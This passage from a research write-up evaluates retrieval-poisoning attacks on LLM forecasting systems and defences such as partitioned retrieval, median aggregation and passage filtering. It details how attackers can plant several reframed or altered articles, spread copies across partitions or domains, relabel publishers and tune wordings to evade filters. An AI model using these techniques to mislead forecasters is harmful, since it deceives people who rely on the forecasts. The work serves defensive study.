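The fall from 82% to 14% comes from the comparison most favourable to the defence, in which all eight undefended runs read the fake article but only one of the eight defended runs could. When the systems searched for themselves, the undefended rates were already low and the confidence intervals overlapped. On ForecastBench, the undefended system made only one forecast, so some of the improvement may come from taking a median of eight rather than from splitting the archive. Rerunning the ordinary eight-run system reversed 9% of the forecasts even without a fake article.

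Contrary to Zhang and Stadie's claim, an article that reaches only one run can move the median by one place in the order, which can be enough to change the sign of a small forecast. Suppose the eight predicted returns are −0.9%, −0.6%, −0.4%, −0.2%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.2%. The median is −0.05%. If a fake article changes the lowest forecast to 5%, the median becomes 0.25%, so the system predicts a rise instead of a fall. Such cases are probably common, since 62% of the ordinary system's forecasts were too small to act on.

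The article could also reach more than one of the eight runs, because the hash assigned each of its two or three passages to a part separately. On average, 14% of the runs retrieved the article, more than the 12.5% maximum if it had never reached more than one run. A designer can prevent this by assigning whole articles to parts instead of passages.

### How copies spread over the parts

An attacker can also publish several versions of a story. If the hash sends each of n planted passages to one of eight parts at random, a given part receives none with probability (7/8)ⁿ. The expected number of parts that contain at least one is therefore

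8 × (1 − (7/8)ⁿ).

The table compares this number with the average number of runs that retrieved a planted passage in the test. The planted passages in this comparison were genuine articles in which Zhang and Stadie had changed one fact, and paraphrases of those altered articles.

| Planted passages | Expected parts that contain one | Chance that five or more parts contain one | Average runs that retrieved one |
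|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 81% | 3.7 |
| 16 | 7.1 | Over 99% | 5.4 |

An attacker who plants five of the eight forecasts fully controls the median, and one who plants four can already put a planted value in one of the two middle places. If the search retrieves all four copies of a planted passage, they land in four different parts 41% of the time.

In each row, about 70% to 76% of the runs whose part of the archive contained a planted passage retrieved one. A search of the whole archive found the single altered article for only 26% of questions. The rate is probably higher with a split archive because each part holds only an eighth of the genuine news, so a planted passage has less competition. Splitting the archive therefore keeps a planted passage out of the other runs but makes it more likely that one run will read it.

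Four invented articles defeated the defence by telling the same story in different ways, for example as earnings news and as news about the wider economy. They raised the reversal rate from 15% to 38%, compared with 33% for the ordinary system with eight runs. On average, about three of the eight runs retrieved one of these articles. Three planted forecasts can't set the median by themselves, but they can raise it to the average of the two highest clean forecasts, which is often enough to change the sign.

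Each of the four articles may also yield two or three passages. The resulting eight to twelve planted passages would reach an average of 5.3 to 6.4 parts.

Dividing an archive into more parts would protect against more planted copies. With 32 parts, sixteen planted passages would land in about 13 parts on average and could never control a majority. But each part of the stock archives would then hold only about 90 to 100 passages, many of them about other companies, and the system would make 32 forecasts per question.

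### Adding a filter

Zhang and Stadie also tried having the forecasting model read each retrieved passage alone and drop any that appeared fabricated. Without partitioning, this filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles but only 35% of the genuine articles with one changed fact. The altered articles have less effect, however. In an undefended system, placing one in the context reversed 32% of opposed forecasts, compared with 74% for an invented article.

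The next table shows the results when each of the eight runs filtered its own passages before making a forecast.

| Planted articles | Reversal rate, partitioned | Reversal rate, partitioned and filtered | Runs with planted text after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 invented | 15% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 4 invented, different framings | 38% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 1 altered | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| 4 altered | 17% | 7% | 15% |
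| 8 altered | 18% | 14% | 23% |
| 16 altered | 26% | 18% | 38% |

The filter removed nearly all the invented articles, and the median limited the effect of the few altered articles that got through. With sixteen altered copies, planted text remained in more than half of the runs on 38% of the questions.

Before the test, Zhang and Stadie decided that an attack would count as beating the combined defence if it raised the reversal rate at least ten points above the rate for four altered copies, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Sixteen copies raised it by 11 points, with an interval from 2 to 20. But the test covered only 42 questions, and the 18% reversal rate was not clearly different from the 9% in a repeat run without an attack. The share of decisions that changed, 17% compared with 9%, was clearer evidence of an effect.

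The altered articles were not optimised to pass the filter. An attacker who tried several wordings and published those that passed might need fewer than sixteen copies.

Both studies report how often an attack succeeded across many questions. Neither gives an influence bound for individual forecasts, and no published test of a retrieval-augmented forecaster appears to. Once a system has eight isolated forecasts, it can calculate the bound without further model calls. For the eight predicted returns in the earlier example, changing one forecast can put the median anywhere between −0.30% and 0.25%. Because that range includes both losses and gains, the predicted direction is not certified even against a single planted article that reaches one run.

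### The cost on days without an attack

Partitioned retrieval changed 21% of the decisions that the ordinary eight-run system made without an attack. Running the ordinary system a second time changed 9%, so about 12 points are due to the defence. On a different set of 80 questions, partitioning changed 25%. The defended systems also declined to make a call more often:

| System | Clean decisions changed | "No call" forecasts | Model calls per question |
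|---|---|---|---|
| Eight runs on the full archive | 9% (repeat run) | 62% | 8 |
| Partitioned | 25% | 70% | 8 |
| Partitioned and filtered | 29% | 76% | 48 |

At least part of the change occurs because all eight runs can read the most informative passages in the ordinary system, but only one run can read each of them after the split. The other runs have to use less relevant articles. Zhang and Stadie found that partitioning also cut the system's response to a genuine new article by about a third.

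In the combined system, the filter also removed 39% of the genuine passages. When Zhang and Stadie applied the same filter to a forecaster that searched once, only 37% of the forecasts large enough to act on stayed that large and kept the same direction.

Partitioning itself requires no more model calls than any other system with eight runs. The combined system makes eight searches, 40 filter calls (one for each of five passages in each run) and eight forecasts. Forecasts from the single-search systems cost about 0.3 cents each, so the 48 model calls would cost at most about 14 cents if each cost as much as a full forecast. The rebuilt AIA Forecaster cost 26 cents per question, so the combined defence is not especially expensive compared with the systems that lead the rankings.

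Zhang and Stadie detected no loss of accuracy from either defence, but their samples were too small to reveal a difference of a few percentage points. The stock questions were also poorly suited to measuring a loss, because the ordinary forecaster had little accuracy to lose. It did about as well as a coin toss, predicting the right direction on 48% of Zhang and Stadie's own questions and 55% of those from ForecastBench. Nobody has published a Brier score for a strong model with and without partitioned retrieval on questions where search is known to help.

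### Forecasters that search the open web

A forecaster that uses a commercial search engine can't restrict a search to one random eighth of the web, because it doesn't own the index and only receives a ranked list for each query. Zhang and Stadie therefore conclude that partitioned retrieval is unavailable to the systems that were most exposed in their tests.

A forecaster can still isolate passages after retrieval, as Xiang and colleagues do, because this does not require control over the index. It could write all its queries from the question alone, pool the search results, forecast from each passage separately, and take the median.

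*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that existing aggregation methods don't cover agents that choose each search after reading the results of the last. It also says the methods fail against coordinated false sources, because they assume that most of the retrieved evidence is benign.

A web forecaster could approximate a partition by assigning each agent a fixed share of all web domains and discarding results from other domains before the agent reads them. Each agent could still choose its own follow-up searches, because a planted page could influence only the agent responsible for its domain. Alur and colleagues already block the largest prediction markets to keep their prices out of the evidence, so blocking domains is practical. With eight agents, each search would have to return about 40 results to leave an agent with five.

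This would not be an exact partition, because the search engine ranks all pages together. A planted page can push a genuine one off the list before the system discards anything, and that can affect another agent's forecast. Zhang and Stadie mention isolation by source as a control but did not test it.

Isolation by source would make repeated articles from one website useless to an attacker, but the attacker could use several websites instead. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) found that attacks on ordinary search agents succeeded more often as the number of different sources rose from one to three, but not when the same source was repeated. Paid press-release services make it easier to use several sources, because many websites may republish the same release.

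The system also needs a reliable way to identify the source. Lu and Zhang tested a list of 2,000 approved publishers on a forecaster that read everything in one prompt. Five fake articles from obscure publishers reversed 14% of the forecasts they contradicted, about the level of noise. When the attacker relabelled the same articles with approved names, they reversed 77%. The domain from which the system downloaded a page is harder to fake than a publisher's name in a crawled file.

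Grouping articles by their original source may improve accuracy too. In the method described in *LEAP* (2026), a model assesses the strength of each piece of evidence, and the assessments are then combined into a forecast. The method can use pages collected by another agent. In a comparison with the evidence held fixed, grouping items from the same original report gave the best Brier score. Grouping by web domain removed more evidence and gave better calibration but a worse Brier score.

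Like any method applied after the search, this one can't undo a planted page's effect on what the agent searched for. It also receives the agent's final answer, which the agent may have written after reading every planted page. A designer who wanted isolation would have to leave that answer out.
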